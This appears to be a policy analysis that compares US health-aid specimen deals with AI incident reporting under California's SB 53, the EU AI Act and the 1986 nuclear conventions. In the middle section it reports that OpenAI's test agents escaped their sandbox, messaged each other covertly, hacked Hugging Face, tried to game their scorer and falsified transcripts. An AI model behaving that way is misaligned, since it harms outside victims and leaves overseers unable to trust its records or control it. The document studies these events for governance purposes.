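The *MOU Template Companion Guide*, the State Department's instructions to its negotiators, requires every memorandum to include a commitment to sign a specimen agreement, but in practice the requirement was negotiable. Kenya, the first country to sign a memorandum, got up to $1.6 billion over five years without a specimen agreement. In *Kenya limits US access to disease outbreak data in new bilateral deal*, Jerving (2025) quoted the health official Ouma Oluga as saying, "This is something that they really wanted." According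 to Bass and colleagues, Kenya agreed to test outbreak specimens jointly instead. Tanzania's health minister said that his country had not signed a specimen agreement either.

Zimbabwe rejected the entire deal in February 2026, partly over the data and specimen clauses. A government spokesman said that under the deal the country would supply raw materials for science with no assurance of getting the resulting products. In September the United States ended all health aid to Zimbabwe, according to *Zambia to sign revised U.S. health deal* (Zimba, 2026). That month it also announced that it would phase out HIV funding for Namibia, which had reportedly objected to some of the same clauses, but neither government publicly linked the phase-out to the objections. Ghana does not appear on Public Citizen's list of signatories.

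Zambia held out for different terms and got a revised agreement. Under a draft memorandum of March 2026, it would have to notify the US government within a day of detecting an outbreak. Public Citizen found that the draft also made the funding conditional on access to mining. On 6 October the health minister, Roma Chilengi, announced a revised agreement with no specimen-sharing conditions and no clauses on sharing individual patients' data. He did not list the one-day notification requirement among the terms removed. Zambia signed the agreement two days later. Chilengi put the American contribution at $1.5 billion over five years.

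Zimbabwe's experience makes the threat of losing aid credible, but Kenya's and Zambia's show that a country can refuse to share specimens and keep its aid. A smaller country can't easily tell in advance whether refusing would end its aid.

### The American case and the objections

Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the strategy behind the deals would "stop outbreaks before they reach our shores". His officials present the aid as an investment that should serve American interests. Jeremy Lewin, who oversees foreign assistance, said the aid should support allies and never benefit unfriendly groups, as Cullinan (2025) reported in *US-Africa Bilateral Deals Steam Ahead*.

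There is also a reasonable public health argument for these agreements. Signing one before an outbreak avoids the kind of legal delay that held up Brazil's Zika specimens. The United States has paid for many of the laboratories and health workers that would detect the next outbreak, and it can develop products that most of its partners can't.

The South Centre objects that the agreements give one country privileged access and weaken Africa's position in the WHO talks. It also warns that overlapping reporting rules could slow cooperation with WHO, and argues that the United States should not demand more than the Regulations do. In a December 2025 paper, it says the United States offers no benefits in return for specimens. That claim is too strong, because the model agreement includes a queue clause, though a weak one.

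In July 2026 the African Group proposed its federated model even though several of its members had signed specimen agreements, so the deals had not obviously made the group abandon its position by then. The more serious problem would come after the annex takes effect. Bass and colleagues warn that a company could ask the US government to choose it as a recipient, and so get a virus sample without signing a benefit contract with WHO. Knowledge Ecology International's plan to make access commitments a condition of selling products would largely close this gap.

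The State Department posted five memoranda online on 13 March 2026 and removed them days later, according to Human Rights Watch. Some texts have since become public, but a health ministry still can't always find out what its neighbour has promised to report to the United States, or how quickly.

### Ebola in May 2026

An outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a less common cause of Ebola disease, soon tested part of these arrangements. It began in the DRC, which had signed its memorandum on 26 February, and reached Uganda, which had signed its own in December. Both countries had also signed specimen agreements.

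WHO learned of suspected cases in the Congolese province of Ituri on 5 May, according to MDLinx's *US. monitoring Ebola outbreak in DRC and Uganda, providing assistance*. The first samples tested negative because the field test couldn't detect this species, and later samples probably degraded on the long journey to Kinshasa, according to the CDC's *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Once laboratories there had usable samples, they identified the virus within 24 hours and sequenced it within another 24. The DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks on 15 May, and WHO declared a PHEIC on 17 May, as the *Partner Situational Awareness Report* (2026) records.

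The CDC (2026) said the two health ministries notified it as soon as they had confirmed cases. If detection means confirmation, they seem to have met the one-day target. If it means the first suspicion, notice to the United States was due about ten days earlier, when WHO already knew of suspected cases. The CDC has an office in the DRC and may have heard informally before the official notice. Most of the delay came from the wrong test and poor transport, which a promise to notify quickly couldn't have fixed.

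We can learn less from the outbreak about the five-day rule. At its briefing on 22 May, the CDC described testing and sequencing in Kinshasa and mentioned no American request for specimens. Because the DRC has a capable laboratory, the CDC may have had little immediate need to request any.

On 27 August the United States gave Uganda doses of MBP134, an experimental treatment, according to allAfrica's *US Gives Uganda Experimental Ebola Treatment As DRC Outbreak Continues to Spread* (2026). By then Uganda had recorded 20 confirmed cases and two deaths and had its outbreak under control, but infected travellers could still arrive from the DRC. The model agreement would not have required this gift because it covers only products developed primarily from a partner's specimens, and a treatment available within four months of the outbreak almost certainly originated earlier.

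## The July 2026 OpenAI incident under California and EU reporting rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and put the agents in an environment that should have had no open internet access. The agents found a way out, communicated with each other, and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days while trying to get a passing score on the test.

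News of the incident and the evidence about it reached outsiders separately, much as outbreak warnings and virus samples do. The news came in incident reports, which are notices from a developer or a state that a dangerous AI event has happened or nearly happened. The evidence was in the logs, which record what the agents received, produced and did, and include transcripts of their reasoning. Investigators may also want model access, which is permission to run or test a model without holding a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model.

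### When OpenAI knew and whom it told

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The others come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and from press reports.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who found out |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules | A team at OpenAI |
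| 27 June | A security alert leads to agents misusing an internal service during a hacking test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of that service | OpenAI's incident responders, who take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which stops the attack itself |
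| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public |
| 19 July | A new alert goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI's security staff |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach | Hugging Face |
| By 21 July | OpenAI informs the European Commission | The Commission |
| 21 July | OpenAI publishes its first account | The public |
| Not known | OpenAI contacts California's authorities | |
| 29 July | Outside investigators begin reading logs | METR |
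| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate reports | The public |

Once OpenAI had made the connection, it told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI had informed them before going public (Foo, 2026). They said the same of Anthropic, whose models had hacked three organisations during tests. It isn't clear when OpenAI contacted California. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

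The delay is much longer if counted from the earlier alerts. On 27 June, staff traced the suspicious activity to the hacking test and decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI told Hugging Face 23 days later. The company writes that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July, and concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

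Outbreak notification has the same weakness, since the 24-hour deadline starts only after assessment. A company, like a health ministry, can hold all the relevant facts for weeks before anyone with authority puts them together. An outsider who sees only the eventual report can't easily tell whether the delay came from honest confusion or a decision to wait.

### What METR could see

OpenAI invited METR to investigate, though no incident-reporting law required it to. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. The three investigators, one from the research group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly.

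OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' raw reasoning to thirty. METR could state whether the removals mattered, and it wrote that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

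In return, METR got more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning. These showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. According to OpenAI's first account, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. It also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries falsified by agents, apparently all in small trials. Falsifying records is a more serious problem than looking for test answers, because a developer relies on those records to notice trouble.

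METR could also check whether OpenAI had given it enough transcripts, which nobody can do with only a written report. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board.

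The investigation still had large gaps. The logs were so long that METR had to use AI agents to read most of them, and the investigators sometimes took a while to notice the agents' mistakes. OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the main model, so METR had its logs but couldn't run new tests on it. The investigation's scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's handling of the incident, and the events in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether the company acted properly on what it knew. According to The Decoder, METR had acknowledged in July that investigating root causes could take weeks or months.

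Investigators who depend on an invitation have a reason to soften their criticism. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and they admit that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. WHO had a similar problem in January 2020, when it praised China in public while its staff complained in private about missing data.

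### What triggers a report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury;
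- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The July incident did not kill or injure anyone, and Hugging Face's losses were presumably far below $1 billion. According to Mission Local, an official from the emergency office said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

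The deception trigger fits more closely than that answer suggests. It doesn't apply to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking. An agent that falsifies its own transcript during a hacking test might therefore still trigger a report. OpenAI could reasonably argue that the agents were trying to fool a scorer rather than its security staff, and that small trials didn't materially raise the risk of catastrophe.

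But the official gave the state's view 16 days before METR published its findings on the falsified transcripts. Whether OpenAI owed California a report depended partly on what was in the logs, and SB 53 doesn't give the emergency office the power to demand them. Similarly, when Indonesia stopped sending flu samples abroad, other countries lost a way to check whether it was reporting its cases.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, did not apply to the July incident because it was not due to take effect until 1 January 2027. Its reporting deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. The version the legislature first passed also covered some incidents that caused no harm, including a model acting on its own in a way that gave evidence of increased danger. Amendments agreed with Hochul then brought the Act's definitions close to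 California's. Like SB 53, the Act requires only a brief report with the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and a short description.

The European Union's AI Act has separate reporting rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 55, developers of the general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds deadlines and detail. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025.

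| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; severe disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger | Two to 15 days under the Code, with five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
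| Content | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Dates, harm, victims, chain of events, model and response; later, a root-cause analysis |
| Later reports | Developer may amend its report | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
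| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

If the Code's five-day deadline applied to the July incident and began running on 20 July, OpenAI had to report to the Commission by 25 July. It had given the Commission some information by 21 July, though an informal briefing may not contain what the Code requires.

The Act may not have applied. It exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents. The exemption fits the main model, which OpenAI used only internally and never meant to release. It fits the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, much less well, because OpenAI was already selling it. OpenAI's report describes agents running on that model inside Hugging Face's systems,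 although with reduced safeguards. It is also debatable whether copying private data counts as serious harm to property.

OpenAI has filed an EU report on a different incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when it received the report. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the deadline.

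California's reports are even harder to see. The California Legislature allowed officials to share them with lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but told officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security first. The public can't get the reports through records requests, and even lawmakers' copies may be redacted if companies claim trade secrecy, according to CalMatters (2025). The emergency office is due to start publishing summary reports in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

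In August OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The company had opposed an earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, giving auditors a right to examine a company's safety practices before anything went wrong.

### Who can demand the logs

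SB 53 requires reports but has almost no provisions on evidence. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, but the law doesn't give any state office the power to demand transcripts or test a model.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore relied on subpoenas, and the state sued on 16 November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

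California is suing OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, seeking court orders, repayment of losses, and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one, and worked constructively with Bonta's office. It also said California was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has found.

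The EU has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, The Next Web reports. The access can include source code. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to Fortune (2026). It can use all of these powers without first receiving an incident report, so a company can't keep its logs private simply by arguing that an incident wasn't reportable. But if the research exemption covers the incident, the company can also challenge the powers.

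The AI Office has used the mildest of them. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

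Within ten days of connecting its agents to the attack, OpenAI was showing complete transcripts to METR investigators, who had agreed on the questions and accepted its redactions. California Attorney General Bonta's office, which could sue, says it received a few dozen redacted messages. Some of the difference may reflect what each asked for, and the subpoena figures come from the party that is suing. But a company has an obvious reason to be more open with a researcher than with a possible plaintiff.

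### Ten incidents and the wait for harm

Current triggers would miss other incidents besides the one in July. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten incidents. For each incident, they asked whether the criteria would have flagged it, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied the facts to see when the answer changed.

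| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate: needs international coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage; mass production of sexual deepfakes; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian-funded influence campaign; data poisoning involving several agents |
| Alert: share information or offer support | An exposed database on a platform for agents; an agent acting strategically against its instructions |
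| Discard: no international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a credible warning sign that nobody passed on |

The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, and less well on harm that builds up. A single deepfake may look minor, but the Grok chatbot produced about 6,700 such images an hour at its peak. Gomez and colleagues found that California's law, unlike EU rules for banks, has no rule for adding related incidents together.

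Gomez and colleagues' most important finding here is that most triggers in SB 53 and the AI Act apply only after harm has happened. Gomez and Machado explain why this is a problem in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, a shorter account of the research. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer will see the theft but probably not what the thief does next. By the time anyone confirms harm, it may be too late to prevent more. Gomez and colleagues identify the deception clause in SB 53 as the only trigger that clearly works without confirmed harm.

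This reading of the laws is persuasive, but the ten incidents are weaker evidence than the term "stress test" implies. The researchers chose the incidents and wrote the criteria they applied to them. They didn't check all ten against SB 53 and the AI Act to count how many each law would miss. Their criteria also excluded the ricin case and the warning that nobody passed on, two of the cases where an early alarm might matter most.

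Gomez and colleagues compare their short list of AI events to the diseases, such as smallpox, that states must always notify under the International Health Regulations. The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. Any of these would require immediate escalation, even if no one had been harmed.

Such a list might have made a difference in OpenAI's case. On 5 July, its staff knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. If that counted as loss of control, and the Code's five-day deadline applied, the Commission would have had a report by 10 July, the day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A regulator might have asked why OpenAI was running the tests again. Or it might have done nothing, since the attack had not yet reached another company.

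An AI list would be hard to apply as clearly as the health list, because a laboratory test can usually show whether a patient has smallpox and no such test exists for "loss of control". If OpenAI had had to notify regulators of each of the 80 or more episodes it reportedly admitted to, they would have had a valuable early picture of the problem, but perhaps also many trivial notices.

The Regulations use the four-question decision chart for anything not on the list, and the AI laws mostly lack an equivalent. An AI version might ask whether the incident was unusual and whether it could spread to other organisations' systems. By 20 July, OpenAI could hardly have answered "no" to either question.

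### Does anyone get paid to report?

Under these rules, a developer can't withhold a report until a government offers it money, legal protection or market access, and reporting doesn't oblige it to hand over logs or weights. International health law likewise separates the duty to report an outbreak from the sharing of pathogen samples. The European Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which is a small reward for signing, but companies that haven't signed must also report.

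Fear of the consequences is a more likely reason for a company to stay silent. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, it faced questions from a coalition of 15 states, subpoenas and a lawsuit in California, and inquiries in Brussels. It could complain that it was punished for reporting, as South Africa did when it promptly reported Omicron and other countries imposed travel bans.

The comparison is limited because South Africa had done nothing to create the variant, while OpenAI built the agents, turned off their safeguards and missed several warnings. Travel bans punish a country for finding a disease, but a lawsuit can make a company pay for harm it caused and give it a reason to test more carefully. Protecting developers from all liability in exchange for reports would remove that incentive and make reporting something they trade for protection.

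OpenAI's July disclosure doesn't show that companies will report despite the legal risk, because OpenAI could not have counted on keeping its involvement secret. By 20 July, Hugging Face had announced the breach, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server.

Incidents that no victim has announced are a better test. The takeover of the German wiki became public only months later, when Reuters connected it to OpenAI. According to PYMNTS, the company said the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. That is a fair point, and the lack of a standard may explain the silence just as well as fear of lawsuits does. Embarrassment and competition could also be reasons. METR's report shows that OpenAI treated some details as trade secrets even while cooperating.

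The EU has tried to reduce the legal risk slightly. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the EU's reporting template states that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This may not reassure a company's lawyers much, because a regulator can still use the report to decide what to investigate. California keeps reports from the public but not from the attorney general, who can fine a developer for breaking SB 53.

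Unlike the International Health Regulations, the California and EU laws allow fines for failing to report. But these fines work only when the law requires a report and someone can discover that it's missing. By the state's own reading, California law did not require a report in July, so OpenAI could have told the emergency office nothing without risking a fine under SB 53.

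## How an international AI rule could separate reports from logs, models and weights

California's and the EU's reporting laws set out when a developer must inform its own authorities, but not what one government owes another when an AI system built in one country does damage in another. The nearest model for such duties between governments comes from nuclear power. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted two conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, one on warning of accidents and one on providing help.

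### The two nuclear conventions of 1986

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies when an accident releases, or will probably release, radioactive material that may cross a border and could matter for another state's safety. The notifying state must "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries that the accident may affect what kind of accident it was, when it happened and, where appropriate, exactly where.

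The notifying state must then "promptly" send whatever information it has on a fixed list of subjects. These include the facility, the known or assumed cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather, monitoring results, protective measures, and the release's likely behaviour over time. A neighbouring government can use this to decide whether to keep children indoors or stop the sale of milk. The list doesn't include reactor designs, fuel samples or the operator's full records. Other governments may use the information freely unless the notifying state gives it in confidence.

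Under the nuclear accident convention, a state gets nothing in return for notifying, and no clause lets it wait for payment or help. The convention requires notification "forthwith" but sets no deadline in hours, which leaves more room for argument than the 24-hour limit in the International Health Regulations. It has 136 parties, including a few international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

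The United Nations' *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets the rules for help between states. It had 128 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020). A state can ask any other party for help, even if the accident began outside its territory. The other state must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it doesn't have to help. It may help for free or ask for its costs to be reimbursed. When deciding whether to charge, it must consider the needs of developing countries and of countries without nuclear facilities, and it can waive reimbursement later.

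Unless the two sides agree otherwise, the state that asked for help also carries most of the legal risk. It may not sue the helpers over damage they cause during the work, and it must compensate them for injuries and lost equipment, except in cases of wilful misconduct.

A government can therefore warn its neighbours without asking for help or incurring costs. States share more sensitive information under the assistance convention. A state requesting help should, where practicable, give the helper the information it needs, and both sides must protect confidential information and use it only for the agreed work. An AI agreement could likewise put warnings under one set of duties and access to logs and models under another.

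An AI rule modelled on the nuclear assistance convention would need to change who controls access. Under the convention, the state where the accident happened decides whether to let anyone in, and a worried neighbour can't demand to inspect the reactor. After an AI incident, the country under attack may want to see the developer's logs even if the developer's government doesn't want help.

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

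The earthquake that led to the Fukushima accident struck Japan at 05:46 UTC on 11 March 2011. The IAEA reached Japan's nuclear regulator at 07:21, offered help at 07:48 and published Japan's first message to other governments at 08:06, two hours and twenty minutes after the earthquake (IAEA, 2011). Japan gave its information under Article 3, which covers voluntary reports of accidents outside the duty to notify. Twenty-two countries offered help, although Japan never invoked the assistance convention.

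Experts whom the IAEA sent to Japan criticised the country for not using the agency's convention on nuclear emergencies, according to a 2011 news story, *Nuclear watchdog slams Japan reaction to Fukushima*. But the two treaties are separate, so Japan could leave one unused without delaying the first warning. Japan's use of Article 3, which covers voluntary reports, is less reassuring, because a government that reports voluntarily avoids conceding that it had a duty to report and may feel freer to stop.

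In autumn 2017, at least fourteen European countries found traces of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that isn't normally in the air, but no government had warned of a release. The IAEA asked its members for measurements and collected about 400. French scientists used them to simulate the release and placed its probable origin in the southern Urals. ASN, France's nuclear regulator, noted in *Detection of traces of ruthenium 106 in the ambient air in France* that no country had told the IAEA it was the source, although the 1986 convention requires the source country to do so.

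European countries learned of the release from their own air filters. A later study named Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel, as the most likely source, according to World Nuclear News' *Study points to Mayak as source of ruthenium release*. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, has always said there was no incident. Even if there was one, Russia could argue that it owed no notice. The duty covers only releases that could matter for another state's radiological safety, and ASN found no health risk in France.

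The IAEA also receives many reports of events that turn out to be harmless. After an earthquake in Japan on 1 January 2024, it heard within little more than an hour that six nuclear plants might be damaged. By midday it had heard that all six were operating normally. Reporting is mandatory only for emergencies that may cross borders, but the IAEA's *From Preparedness to Resilience* encourages countries to report smaller events that might worry the public.

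### Proposals for AI warnings between states

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out, and that governments are demanding change. Proposals for governments to warn each other differ mainly in how binding they are.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes the firmest proposal. It responds to the flood of sexual deepfakes from the Grok chatbot in the winter of 2025–2026. Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Britain and France investigated, and its developer, xAI, blocked the images only where they were illegal. The article proposes a network of national AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. The network would include China, and its members would have a binding duty to exchange "incident data" within 24 to 48 hours whenever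 an AI harm crosses borders. Separate agreements between major economies would require a regulator that receives a notice to respond as far as its own law allows.

Just Security attaches no aid, technology or model access to the notice. But "incident data" could mean a paragraph or a terabyte of logs, and a developer that would send a paragraph within a day would contest a request for the logs for weeks. The duty to respond could also discourage reporting. A government that wants to protect its leading AI company may hesitate to send a notice that obliges other regulators to act against that company, much as countries fear that reporting an outbreak will bring travel bans.

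In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about binding rules. They argue that rivalry between the United States and China makes such rules nearly impossible until a crisis forces governments to act. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, in modules that negotiators can match to whatever crisis comes. Crossing an agreed "red line" would activate set procedures, such as reporting threats from AI-designed biological weapons. They also recommend emergency lines between governments, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington.

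The nuclear conventions support the argument about timing. Governments adopted them within five months of Chernobyl, and the preamble to the assistance convention mentions guidelines the IAEA was already working on. But one success is weak evidence, and Wilkinson and colleagues themselves describe COVID-19 as a crisis that produced little lasting cooperation.

Their recommendations also don't make a warning conditional on aid or access. They are weaker on what companies would disclose. Wilkinson and colleagues ask companies to share information that has no "national security or competition implications", but a company could say that almost anything useful about a failure of its best model has both.

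Governments have gone less far. The United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Such a line doesn't oblige a government to call, so there is no duty yet to which either side could attach a condition.

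In October Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. It would begin with shared incident categories and a secure way to report. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow but set no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Shared categories matter because two governments can't compare reports if one counts an escaped test agent as an incident and the other doesn't.

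### What governments might want in return

The country that has a virus is often poor, and the companies that want the virus are in rich countries. AI differs because the developer's country usually has both the model and the money. Wilkinson and colleagues write that most developing countries have no frontier AI of their own, depend on technology from the United States or China, and care more about getting computing power and training data than about writing their own rules.

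Those countries could withhold reports, because some failures will appear first among their users. For example, a health chatbot might start giving dangerous advice in a language that its developer barely tested. The local government could report this at once, or withhold the report until the developer's country offered computing power or a local testing centre. That would resemble Indonesia's bargain over bird flu, except that Indonesia bargained with virus samples rather than the warning itself.

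Rich countries could attach conditions too. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest starting emergency teams of experts among allies that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes group of English-speaking countries. Allies may well trust each other with more detail, but if warnings travel only within such a group, a country outside it has to join or buy access before it hears about an attack on its own hospitals.

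A better use of AI benefits is to pay for detection before an incident happens. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend crisis training for countries with little technical capacity, regional crisis centres, and shared laboratories for investigating incidents. There is a small precedent in Article 8 of the notification convention, which lets a state without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear state outside the treaty ask the IAEA to study a radiation monitoring system for it. The state qualifies because of its location, regardless of what it has reported, so it gains nothing by delaying a report.

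### Dividing the evidence into layers

A government reporting an AI incident could send anything from two lines of text to a copy of the model. None of these proposals divides that range into layers. The layers below are one way to do it, and their conditions and deadlines are suggestions, some borrowed from the nuclear conventions or from METR's investigation of OpenAI.

| Layer | Who holds it | Danger of release | Plausible condition | Plausible deadline |
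|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice: what happened, when, and who may be at risk | The developer, then its government; sometimes the victim | Low, mostly embarrassment and lawsuits | None | 24 hours from the first alert that points to an outside system |
| Technical indicators: server addresses, stolen accounts, the flaw the system used | The developer; the victim has some | Moderate, because attackers could use a flaw that nobody has fixed | Use for defence only; no publication before a fix | 12 hours after the notice, then updates |
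| Logs | The developer, cloud companies and victims | High: private data, trade secrets and hacking methods | Confidentiality, limited redaction, reading on site | Preserve at once; open to investigators within 10 days |
| Supervised model access | The developer | High, because testers may draw out dangerous abilities | Vetted testers and agreed tests on the developer's computers | About 30 days |
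| Weights | The developer | Extreme, because anyone with a copy can strip its safeguards | No transfer | None |

Starting the first deadline at an alert avoids a weakness of the health rules, which let a ministry decide when its assessment is finished. Security software records the time of each alert, so an investigator can check later when the 24 hours began. The drawback is more false alarms, because developers would have to report before they knew what an alert meant.

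Technical indicators are the hardest to classify, as sequence data was in the health talks, because they help to warn others but are also part of the evidence. A fair test is whether the recipient can protect itself without them. A neighbour can't plan for fallout without knowing the size and direction of the release, which is why the 1986 list includes both. Similarly, a hospital can't reset a stolen password without knowing which one was stolen. By that test, indicators should be shared with the notice, with nothing required in return.

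Agreement on sharing indicators should be easier to reach than it was for genomes, because a company can sell a vaccine designed from a genome, while a list of stolen passwords earns no royalties. But sharing indicators creates a security risk, since a government that learns of an unfixed flaw in widely used software could use it for spying. The developer's country could first send other countries a way to block the attack, such as addresses to cut off or a feature to disable, and give the details of the flaw only to the software's maker. Other countries would get the full description once a fix existed.

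The urgent duty for logs is to keep them, because companies routinely delete records to save money and nobody can investigate a deleted log. Developers also need to keep the model in a form that can be tested. METR couldn't test a model that OpenAI had encrypted. A rule could let a developer shut down a dangerous model at once but require the developer to keep a secure copy that it can run again for investigators.

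Other countries could learn most of what they need by running the model under supervision, without receiving its weights. Demanding the weights would probably also cause the agreement to fail. Wilkinson and colleagues write that China can't accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. American companies would presumably object just as strongly.

### One incident under two rules

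Suppose a developer in country A is testing hacking agents. At hour 0 an alert shows that some have left the test environment and have working passwords for a company in country B that stores hospital records. The developer shuts down the agents it can find, but others keep running on rented servers abroad and will try the passwords at hour 50.

Under the separated rule, A must send the notice and indicators whatever B does. Under the tied rule, A has to send them only after B promises confidentiality and agrees not to sue the developer, and B can ask for access to the model in exchange for those promises.

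| Time | Separated rule | Tied rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The developer receives the alert | The developer receives the alert |
| Hour 20 | The developer tells A's government | The developer tells A's government |
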